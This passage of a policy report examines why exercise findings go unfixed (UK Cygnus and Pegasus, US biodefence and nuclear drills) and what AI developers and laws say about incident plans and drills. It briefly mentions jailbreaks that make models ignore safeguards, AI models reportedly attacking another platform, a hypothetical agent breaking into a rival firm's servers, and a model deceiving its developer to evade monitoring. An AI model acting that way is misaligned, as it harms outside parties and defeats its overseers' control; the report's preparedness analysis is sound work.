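Suppose the AI company holds its exercise, and the "other firm's" call to the public number goes unanswered because the switchboard closes at weekends. An evaluator records the fault, which could keep the company from learning of an incident until Monday. The repair looks easy, but the finding still has to get through six steps.

| Step | What should happen to the unanswered call | How the step commonly fails |
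|---|---|---|
| Record it | The after-action report says that nobody answers the public number from Friday evening to Monday morning | Nobody writes a report, or the report says that "external communication could improve" |
| Judge its severity | The plan owner rates it serious, because a victim outside the company has no other way in | Forty findings get the same rating, and managers start with the easy ones |
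| Assign an owner and a deadline | The head of facilities, who runs the switchboard, has until 1 March | The report assigns the finding to "all teams" |
| Fund it | The finance director approves an answering service | The request waits for next year's budget |
| Verify the change | Someone from another team rings the number at midnight on a Saturday | The head of facilities sends in a signed contract, and the plan owner marks the finding closed |
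| Exercise it again | In the next exercise the caller has to reach the duty executive while other things are going wrong | The next exercise has a different theme |

Most findings can be lost even when each step usually works. If each of the six steps succeeds 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 38% of findings get through all of them. The FBI often failed at the first step, and could give its reviewers only 25 reports on 936 exercises.

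The hardest failure to notice is a finding that has been marked closed although the problem remains. For example, a company may hire an answering service to fix a problem with its switchboard, and the service may answer promptly, but the operator may not have the duty executive's number. Secrecy can also keep a finding from being acted on at any stage. The company's lawyers have good reasons to restrict a report that an intruder could use or a plaintiff could quote, but the head of facilities may then never hear about the switchboard problem.

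### Exercise Cygnus and the 2011 influenza strategy

In 2011 the British government adopted a pandemic strategy that dealt only with influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, disagreed. Its *Module 1* report (2024) criticises the strategy for planning to cope with the sick and dying without considering how to stop the disease from spreading. The strategy expected healthy people to carry on as normal and barely considered which restrictions would be proportionate. England's health service had a separate programme for rare, dangerous infections that routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation, but nobody had planned to expand it for a pandemic.

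Exercise Cygnus tested the UK's preparations for an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved nations, the health service and elsewhere. The scenario was set seven weeks into a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The first step therefore worked well, because the report stated the problem clearly.

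In February 2017 a ministerial sub-committee discussed pandemic influenza, which the Prime Minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the UK faced. According to the Inquiry, nobody there mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. Ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and taking "more radical measures" to control transmission, and they wanted planners to work from pandemics with different characteristics. In March officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do this work, but its plan, dated April, left out all three ideas. The sub-committee never met again, so it could not question the omissions.

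The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat, warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme" at the Department of Health. In April 2018 two ministers reported that a lot had been achieved and gave the board another year. It held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

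The UK had carried out at most eight of the 22 lessons when the virus arrived in January 2020, since 14 were still incomplete that June. Scotland kept its own count and had completed 14. The board had finished a draft influenza bill, which became the starting framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although the UK government (2026) acknowledges in its new pandemic strategy that the draft lacked some of the powers needed. The UK had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or reviewing the 2011 strategy. Officials in Wales seem to have waited for that review before doing their own work.

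Officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had also made the government "match fit", because it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to the pandemic response. It had also built up stocks of medicines. His argument has some merit, but those people hadn't done the work on social care. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It also noted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had drawn Cabinet Office staff away from other tasks. At that rate, changes that are put off whenever something urgent comes up will be put off in most years.

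Secrecy also made it harder for councils to act on exercise findings. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships in which councils, police and health services plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. It didn't learn of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus disease MERS, until 2022. The association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed what councils were planning.

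The Inquiry believes the UK would have been "far better prepared" if governments had acted on all their past exercises. That is probably right, but completing the 22 lessons from Cygnus would have achieved only part of that improvement. The Cygnus scenario began seven weeks into an influenza pandemic, so participants never had to try to stop the virus from spreading. No exercise in any of the four nations had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Separate work on large-scale quarantine had begun, but the Department of Health put it on hold in a "workload prioritisation exercise".

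### Exercise Pegasus and the promised report

The Inquiry recommended in July 2024 that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that, unless national security prevents it, governments publish two documents after every civil emergency exercise: a report within three months of the exercise ending, and an action plan setting out who will do what within six months.

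Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of this approach. Its three main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to a ministerial statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The choice of virus and the decision to start at the beginning of the outbreak both answered criticism of Cygnus. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, Baroness Anderson told the House of Lords in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Finn objected that separate days with weeks between them can't reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister replied that exercises also help people get to know each other and their jobs, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

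If counted from 30 October, the Inquiry's deadlines would have fallen at the end of January 2026 for the report and the end of April for the action plan. But the UK government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, and in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), a minister promised one report on all four phases. The government now says that report will appear by winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. It can argue that the exercise hasn't ended until every phase has, but that reading would let an organisation postpone a three-month deadline indefinitely by adding phases.

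The government published some early findings from Pegasus in its pandemic strategy of 25 March 2026, which replaced the 2011 strategy. The exercise had shown a need for clearer decision-making roles and better guidance, particularly for local responders. It had also shown that departments needed to agree who gets protective equipment first. Earlier exercises had raised some of the same problems. Protective equipment had come up repeatedly, and one lesson of Cygnus was the need for a central store of guidance and plans.

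The new strategy assigns owners better than the work that followed Cygnus did, since most of its actions have a lead department. It is also backed by about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. However, it sets few deadlines before 2030. One is March 2027, for a new draft bill covering every kind of pandemic. Local funding is less certain. Lord Scriven told the Lords that local resilience forums lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained during Pegasus, and the minister expressed only a hope that an answer would follow.

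Some dates have already slipped. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) promised to publish guidance by the end of 2025 on what each department must do before and during an emergency. In March 2026 the strategy still listed its publication as a task for "between now and 2030". A delay of a few months hardly matters in itself, but the Cygnus work also began with one missed deadline.

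The same Cabinet Office document marks the Inquiry's first recommendation, for a simpler structure, as closed, citing a new ministerial committee on resilience. That is reasonable, because the recommendation was about structure. But ministers also had a committee in February 2017, so a better check would be whether the new one is still meeting in 2028, when something else is urgent. Regular public progress reports may help with this. Scotland published updates in January and July 2026. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) is a government's assessment of its own work, but readers can compare one update with the next.

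### 74 biological exercises in the United States

American agencies held many more exercises, with a similar result. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 joint federal exercises for biological incidents, including anthrax attacks and influenza pandemics, between 2009 and 2019. GAO analysed 19 after-action reports from exercises and real incidents and found that problems described in them persisted during COVID-19, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

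The agencies had plans and wrote reports, but they didn't routinely look at the results together for patterns. A shared fault can look minor in each agency's own report. If four departments each record a small delay in getting laboratory results, each may treat it as a local nuisance, and nobody notices that the problem is national. Even when a gap is found, action to close it often doesn't happen and nobody tracks it later, Chris Currie of GAO said in Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*.

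One of GAO's 16 recommendations was that an existing interagency team monitor findings from exercises and real incidents and recommend action on them (American Hospital Association, 2021). The White House rewrote the national biodefence strategy in October 2022 and changed who oversees it, but GAO concluded in a later review that preparedness still needed strengthening. A GAO official also told Federal News Network that nobody had done a really comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19. The pandemic as a whole may therefore have been reviewed less thoroughly than some of the exercises before it.

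### Exercises around American nuclear plants

The United States is much stricter about nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, made adequate emergency planning a condition of operating one. The NRC inspects each plant's preparations. FEMA evaluates the surrounding states and counties, which would have to warn, shelter or evacuate the public, and the NRC relies on FEMA's findings. The rules described here are those of early 2025, and the details may change because President Trump ordered the NRC that May to rewrite its regulations.

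Every two years, each nuclear power plant holds an exercise with the authorities around it, and FEMA evaluators assess the response against set criteria. A Level 1 finding, the most serious, is a failure that puts in doubt whether the authorities could protect the public. They are expected to correct it and demonstrate the correction within about 120 days. For a Level 2 finding, they have until the next exercise. Evaluators record errors in the written plan separately. They sometimes let responders repeat a failed task the same day.

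The NRC can enforce these findings. If it decides that there is no longer reasonable assurance that the public would be protected, and the faults remain after four months, it has to consider shutting down the reactor. A shutdown can cost the owner about a million dollars a day, even if the fault lies with a county, so the owner has a strong reason to help fix it. Plant owners pay for FEMA's programme through fees, and they often buy equipment for local responders too. A sheriff who needs new radios before the next exercise can ask the plant owner, who has money and also needs him to pass. The British officials trying to expand social care had no wealthy company with a similar stake in their success.

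The NRC's reluctance to carry out the threat weakens it. In 1983 the NRC voted three to two to keep the Indian Point reactors, north of New York City, running despite gaps in local preparations. In 2003 the four counties around the plant refused to certify their plans, but FEMA and the NRC accepted them anyway. The threat also doesn't get everything fixed. GAO reported in 2001 that the NRC had found weaknesses in emergency preparedness at Indian Point 2 over several years, such as delays in activating the pagers that called in staff, and that most of the weaknesses remained uncorrected.

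Critics of the exercises say that passing has become the aim. Participants know the date, and FEMA and the state agree beforehand which actions responders will perform and which they will only describe. Bus drivers may explain their route without driving it, and residents stay at home. For many years the scenarios usually escalated step by step to a large release of radiation, because that gave every agency something to demonstrate, so experienced participants could guess what was coming. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed Indian Point's plans on behalf of New York State in 2003 and thought they were designed more to comply with regulations than to protect people from radiation.

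The NRC accepted part of this criticism. Since 2011 its rules have required plants to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, which must include an attack on the plant, an emergency that becomes severe very quickly, and one with little or no radioactive release. This makes the exercises harder to predict, though a county that last faced an attack scenario six years ago can make a good guess that the next exercise will include one.

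A predictable exercise is still useful for basic tasks. Sirens have to sound and buses have to arrive whatever has gone wrong at the reactor, and a test every two years gives a county a reason to keep both in order. The nuclear industry often cites Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where in 1985 officials used the plan for a nearby nuclear plant to evacuate about 10,000 people from the fumes of a fire at a sewage works. That is encouraging, but it is one favourable case chosen by an interested party. No American plant has had a large release of radioactive material since the exercises began, so nobody knows how well the system would work in one.

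### Why some findings get fixed

The nuclear system differs from the British one in several ways that plausibly matter. It sets a short deadline for fixing serious faults, has outsiders watch people perform the corrected task, repeats the exercise on a fixed schedule, and puts the penalty on a party that can afford the repair. The evidence that any one of these matters is fairly weak, because nuclear plants have all of them and nobody has tested them separately.

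The faults also differ in how hard they are to fix. A county can replace a siren in 120 days, but no government can build spare capacity into its social care system in that time. This may explain some of the contrast, but it can't explain all of it, because reviewing the 2011 strategy needed mainly officials' time, and they hadn't finished that after three years either.

Publishing findings probably helps, especially when the people who need them are outside the organisation, as English councils were, but it isn't enough by itself. GAO publishes its recommendations and follows them up for years, yet in 2023 the US health department still hadn't carried out most of those on public health emergencies.

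Managers who fear a penalty for failing an exercise may ask for an easier one, so it matters what the penalty is for. Under the nuclear rules, a county that fails an exercise gets a chance to correct the fault, and the reactor's operation is at risk only if the fault remains. An AI company could do the same. If an exercise found that the switchboard didn't answer, the company would not penalise the head of facilities, but it would hold the next agent test until someone from another team had rung at midnight on a Saturday and reached the duty executive.

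## What AI developers have published about their plans, owners and drills

A real AI developer could already have a rule like that without anyone outside the company knowing, because developers have good reasons to keep their response plans private. They do publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the protections they will add as those abilities grow. Some of these frameworks have contained promises about incidents, and outsiders can track these promises across dated versions.

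### Anthropic's promise to run exercises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic promised under the heading "Readiness" to develop internal procedures for incidents, and gave three examples:

- Pausing training because a model has reached one of the policy's thresholds for dangerous abilities
- Responding to a security incident involving model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy
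- Responding to severe vulnerabilities in a model already in use, such as a "jailbreak" that gets it to ignore its safeguards, if necessary by restricting access

Anthropic added: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

Anthropic promised to hold exercises but didn't specify how often or what kind, so two short meetings would arguably have been enough. Still, the policy had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included handling reports of noncompliance. An employee who noticed that no exercises were happening could therefore report it to the officer as a violation of the policy.

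Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, doesn't include the promise. Its governance chapter has eight commitments on matters such as whistleblowing and outside review, but none on incident response. The overview of Anthropic's planned safety measures doesn't mention exercises either, although it also draws on other company documents. Anthropic almost certainly dropped the promise in the rewrite of February 2026, because *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had the same chapters. The changelog describes that version as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. Its notes on the four later versions don't mention exercises.

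There may be a harmless explanation, since Anthropic wants to keep the policy to its most central measures and deal with legal requirements in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 ahead of a new Californian law. In the announcement, Anthropic says the framework covers how it responds to safety incidents, but doesn't mention exercises. An undated Anthropic document describes an emergency alerting and response system through which staff can report harmful uses of the company's services. The policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 for responding rapidly to new jailbreaks and passing difficult cases to human reviewers. The company has clearly thought about incidents and may well hold exercises without promising them.

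The change still makes Anthropic harder to check. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but a reviewer working from version 3.4 has no particular reason to ask when the last exercise took place. A similar check ended at the US Justice Department in 2005, when an official removed crisis plans from the checklist for inspecting prosecutors' offices.

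Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has much of the authority that a plan owner needs. The officer oversees the resources for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, and signs off the company's risk reports together with the chief executive. Anthropic's list of the officer's duties doesn't include keeping an incident plan current, but the company says the list is incomplete.

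Version 3.4 also doesn't name an incident commander. Version 2.2 came a little closer. If a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgaps such as blocking some of its answers. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. This procedure works when there is time for a meeting, but an engineer responding on a Saturday night would also need to know who has authority to act if neither of them answers the phone.

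### OpenAI's two frameworks and its Preparedness team

The highest danger level in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "critical". OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could work out better controls, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Several experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached that level by July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the level depends on what a model can do, which may take weeks of testing to establish, so it is a poor activation threshold for an attack already under way.

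In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has a section on "critical safety incidents", which covers detection, triage, investigation, response and external reporting, and a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote it in response to Californian and European rules. Anthropic's public account of incident response is also in a document written with regulators in mind. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

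In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, as distinct from regulators, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) includes the admission "Right now we don't have one". Without such a policy, a company has to decide during each incident, when its lawyers and press officers are busiest, whether to warn other firms that might face the same danger.

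It also became harder in 2026 to tell who leads this work at OpenAI. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February, ran the team for about five months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

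OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers. Scandinaro has moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement because, as TNW points out, a central risk team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may be able to act. But some incidents would involve two specialists at once, such as a model breaking into the computers of a biological laboratory, and somebody would need the authority to tell both of them what to do. Jain may have that authority, but OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow work on its next model in early August, so outsiders can't tell who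 would make such a decision in an emergency.

If OpenAI's response plan listed the head of Preparedness as someone for staff to call, the plan's owner had to update every such entry the week Scandinaro moved.

### The Future of Life Institute's test of readiness

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index. For the edition of late 2025 it sent them a survey that included a question on emergency response. The Chinese developer Z.ai replied that it had:

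- Held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- Written a formal response plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- Tested, in the past 12 months, a rapid return to an earlier version of a model and a rapid restriction of what a model can do, such as browsing the web
- Arranged 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular kinds of danger, such as biological or cyber ones

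These are good criteria because each is specific enough for a company to fail. A company either held a live drill in the past year or didn't, whereas nobody can show that it isn't "committed to safety". Z.ai's claim that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours is less impressive than it sounds. After an alarm at 23:40 about a model in public use, the faulty version might still be running somewhere at 11:30 the next morning.

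The main weakness is that companies report on themselves. The US Justice Department once counted crisis plans as complete because its prosecutors' offices had said so by e-mail, although most of the plans were poor. Z.ai's answers may all be true, but an outsider would want to see at least the date of the drill and a list of what went wrong.

OpenAI answered the survey in its own words, reporting formal response plans for key areas of its operations. These included protocols for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, "response leads" and on-call rotations. It also said it could quickly withdraw a model everywhere or restrict what the model could do. It had used this ability within the previous year, when an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. A real withdrawal is better evidence than a drill that the mechanism works, but it is weaker evidence about who can authorize a withdrawal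 at night and how quickly, since a flattering chatbot can usually be dealt with during working hours.

OpenAI's printed answer covers part of the test. It describes a plan, thresholds and something like a roster, but no live drill or named commander. The institute made cuts before printing the answer, so OpenAI may have said more. The index has no survey answer on this subject from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

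The institute also looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents, and recorded "No information found" for all five. OpenAI's new framework has since provided at least some of that information. Two companies had promised to inform governments about dangerous models, though not about incidents. Google DeepMind aimed to share relevant information if one of its models posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its basic level. That promise is also absent from version 3.4 of its policy.

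Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other firms.

### What companies have rehearsed

OpenAI has taken part in at least one exercise with the government. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms ran the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. The exercise simulated an attack on an AI system, so it has limited bearing on the Saturday-night case, in which the company's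 own agent does the damage.

By October 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might come from a company's own agents or from someone misusing a model. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

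The planning Curi describes is mostly political. The companies test themselves against worst-case scenarios, but their main concern is educating members of Congress before one happens. They assume that Democrats, stronger after the November elections, would move fast to shut down AI, and they want to shape the laws that politicians would then turn to.

Some of this belongs in a response plan. A company whose model has cut off a city's water will have to talk to ministers and legislators within hours, and it will do so better if it already knows them. But an exercise about Congress mainly tests the policy team. The engineer on call doesn't take part, so nobody learns whether she can stop the model or whether the water company can reach her. The exercise could produce an excellent press statement without revealing that the plan still lists the phone number of a director who has left.

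Curi may have heard about only one kind of exercise, since the people who talk to political reporters tend to work on politics. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. These exercises sound broader than lobbying, but they also sound like tabletop exercises, so they probably didn't test an actual shutdown. The statement includes no dates, findings or corrections. Anthropic declined to comment.

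### What is public about each company

The table lists what these sources establish about five developers. If an item is marked "not in" a document, the company may still have it but keep it private.

| Company | Written response plan | Plan owner | Commander who can stop training or deployment | Drill schedule | Report of a drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Incident response is part of its compliance framework (December 2025) | An officer is responsible for the safety policy; no owner of a response plan in that policy (July 2026) | Not in the safety policy (July 2026) | Exercises promised without dates (May 2025); not in the safety policy (July 2026) | Declined to comment on exercises (October 2026) |
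| OpenAI | Reports having formal plans (late 2025); a section on incidents in its governance framework (May 2026) | A chapter on responsibility for risk in the same framework (May 2026) | Reports "response leads"; their powers are not in its survey answer (late 2025) | Not in its survey answer (late 2025) | Confirms exercises but gives no results (October 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Not in the index's incident entry (late 2025) | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry |
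| Meta | Not in the index's incident entry (late 2025) | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry |
| xAI | Not in the index's incident entry (late 2025) | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | Not in the entry |

None of this shows that the developers lack plans, commanders or drills. The clearest case of something missing is a policy for public reporting at OpenAI, because the company has admitted on record that it doesn't have one.

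The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the least informative. The index's incident entries mostly cover how companies report to governments, the public and one another, so a company that had a good internal plan but disclosed little would look the same as one with no plan. All three companies had safety frameworks by then. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the third version of Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025, version 1.1 of Meta's from July and xAI's from August.

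An AI developer could publish four facts about its last exercise without helping an intruder: the date, the type, the number of serious faults found and the number fixed. American nuclear plants have outsiders watch their exercises, so publishing this much would be reasonable.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score and recorded the passage that supported it. If *s* is a company's score on a criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then:

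overall score = sum of *w* × *s* over all criteria

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what they call a peer ceiling, by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion:

peer ceiling = sum of *w* × (highest *s* among the 12 companies)

The ceiling was 54%. A company could therefore triple the median score just by copying the best existing practice on every point.

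The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some of the science needed to analyse AI risks doesn't exist yet. This seems right for incident response in particular, because naming a commander and two deputies requires agreement among executives but no research.

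Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also tended to use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

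The scores are a poor guide to how a company would perform in an incident. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. The overall score also combines four very different groups, which seem to count equally because their separate ceilings average 54%. A company with perfect governance and nothing else would therefore score 25%, which is above the median. Anthropic's scores predate version 3 of its policy.

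Holding companies to their written promises can discourage them from making any. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we may run exercises" to "we will run one every six months". A grader who gives credit for specific promises encourages companies to make them, but a low mark harms a company much less than a fine.

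The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. After they finished their paper, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold exercises, and that change is hard to judge for the same reason. Anthropic could have clarified in one more line of the changelog whether the exercises had stopped, moved to another document or continued in private.

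## What laws and official guidance ask of AI developers and governments

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a large AI developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement may not have covered Anthropic's dropped promise, because the company wrote a separate document with the law in mind. A developer is large under the law if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

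Similar laws in two other states take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with it.

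| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written response plan | Public description of how the company responds to incidents | The same, "in detail" | Public safety framework; the bill's summary doesn't mention incident response | Code: processes for tracking and reporting serious incidents |
| Named owner of the plan | No | No, but three named contacts for official inquiries | None in the summary | Code: executives responsible for managing the response |
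| Exercises | No | No | None in the summary | No |
| Periodic review | Framework, yearly | Framework, yearly | Framework, yearly | Code: framework, yearly |
| Deadline for notifying authorities | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

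All four sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents, but none appears to require them to practise responding to one. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, for example, lists yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no exercises. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, warns against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". The warning is right, although the forum represents AI companies, which would rather have fewer reporting duties.

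### Plans, owners and reviews under the state laws

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply by writing a few sentences about its approach, even if its internal plan still listed a security director who had left.

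The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. The wording is stricter, but a company may redact what it must to protect its cybersecurity, which would reasonably include the names and commands an engineer needs during an incident.

New York's rule on contacts is better. Each large developer must give the state a first, second and third person to call, and renew the statement every two years or whenever the information materially changes. If 20% of staff change jobs each year and the company forgets to update its statement, the chance that all three are still in post after two years is about 26%, but the chance that at least one is still there is about 95%. However, these contacts answer official inquiries, and the law doesn't require them to maintain the response plan or give them power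 to stop a model.

All three states require a yearly review of the framework, which is sensible for a policy but much too infrequent for a contact list.

Illinois law comes closest to checking whether a company follows its own written plans. It is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These are compliance audits, so an auditor may have little reason to ask about exercises unless the company's framework promises them.

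### What developers have to report, and to whom

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's deadline is 72 hours, starting as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't delay the report by waiting for proof. In Illinois, the report goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

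In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". Unless the plan already specifies which one, someone at the company may have to decide within 24 hours whether to call the police, the FBI or a hospital regulator.

The Saturday-night alarm itself would probably not count as a critical safety incident. California and New York define one as any of the following:

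- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

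If an agent reaches another firm's servers but an engineer stops it before anyone is injured, these two laws would let the company keep the incident private, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes. Near misses are the least harmful way to learn about rare disasters, but most of them fall outside the definition because nobody is injured.

It is also unclear what a state will do with the reports it receives. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report but has no legal duty to respond to the incident. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions that reach legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office will send the legislature a yearly summary without company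 names. A rival developer running similar tests might learn from the summary that two incidents happened, but not what to change.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Code comes closest to naming an owner for the incident-response plan, because it makes members of a company's executive management responsible for managing the response. That duty could include keeping a plan current and rehearsing it, but a company could also read it as starting only when an incident occurs.

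The fines differ far more than the duties do. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The maximum fines in Illinois match New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report.

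### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents during training and evaluation. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, ExecutiveGov reports. In the document, "SI agent" therefore means an AI agent, which need not be more intelligent than a person.

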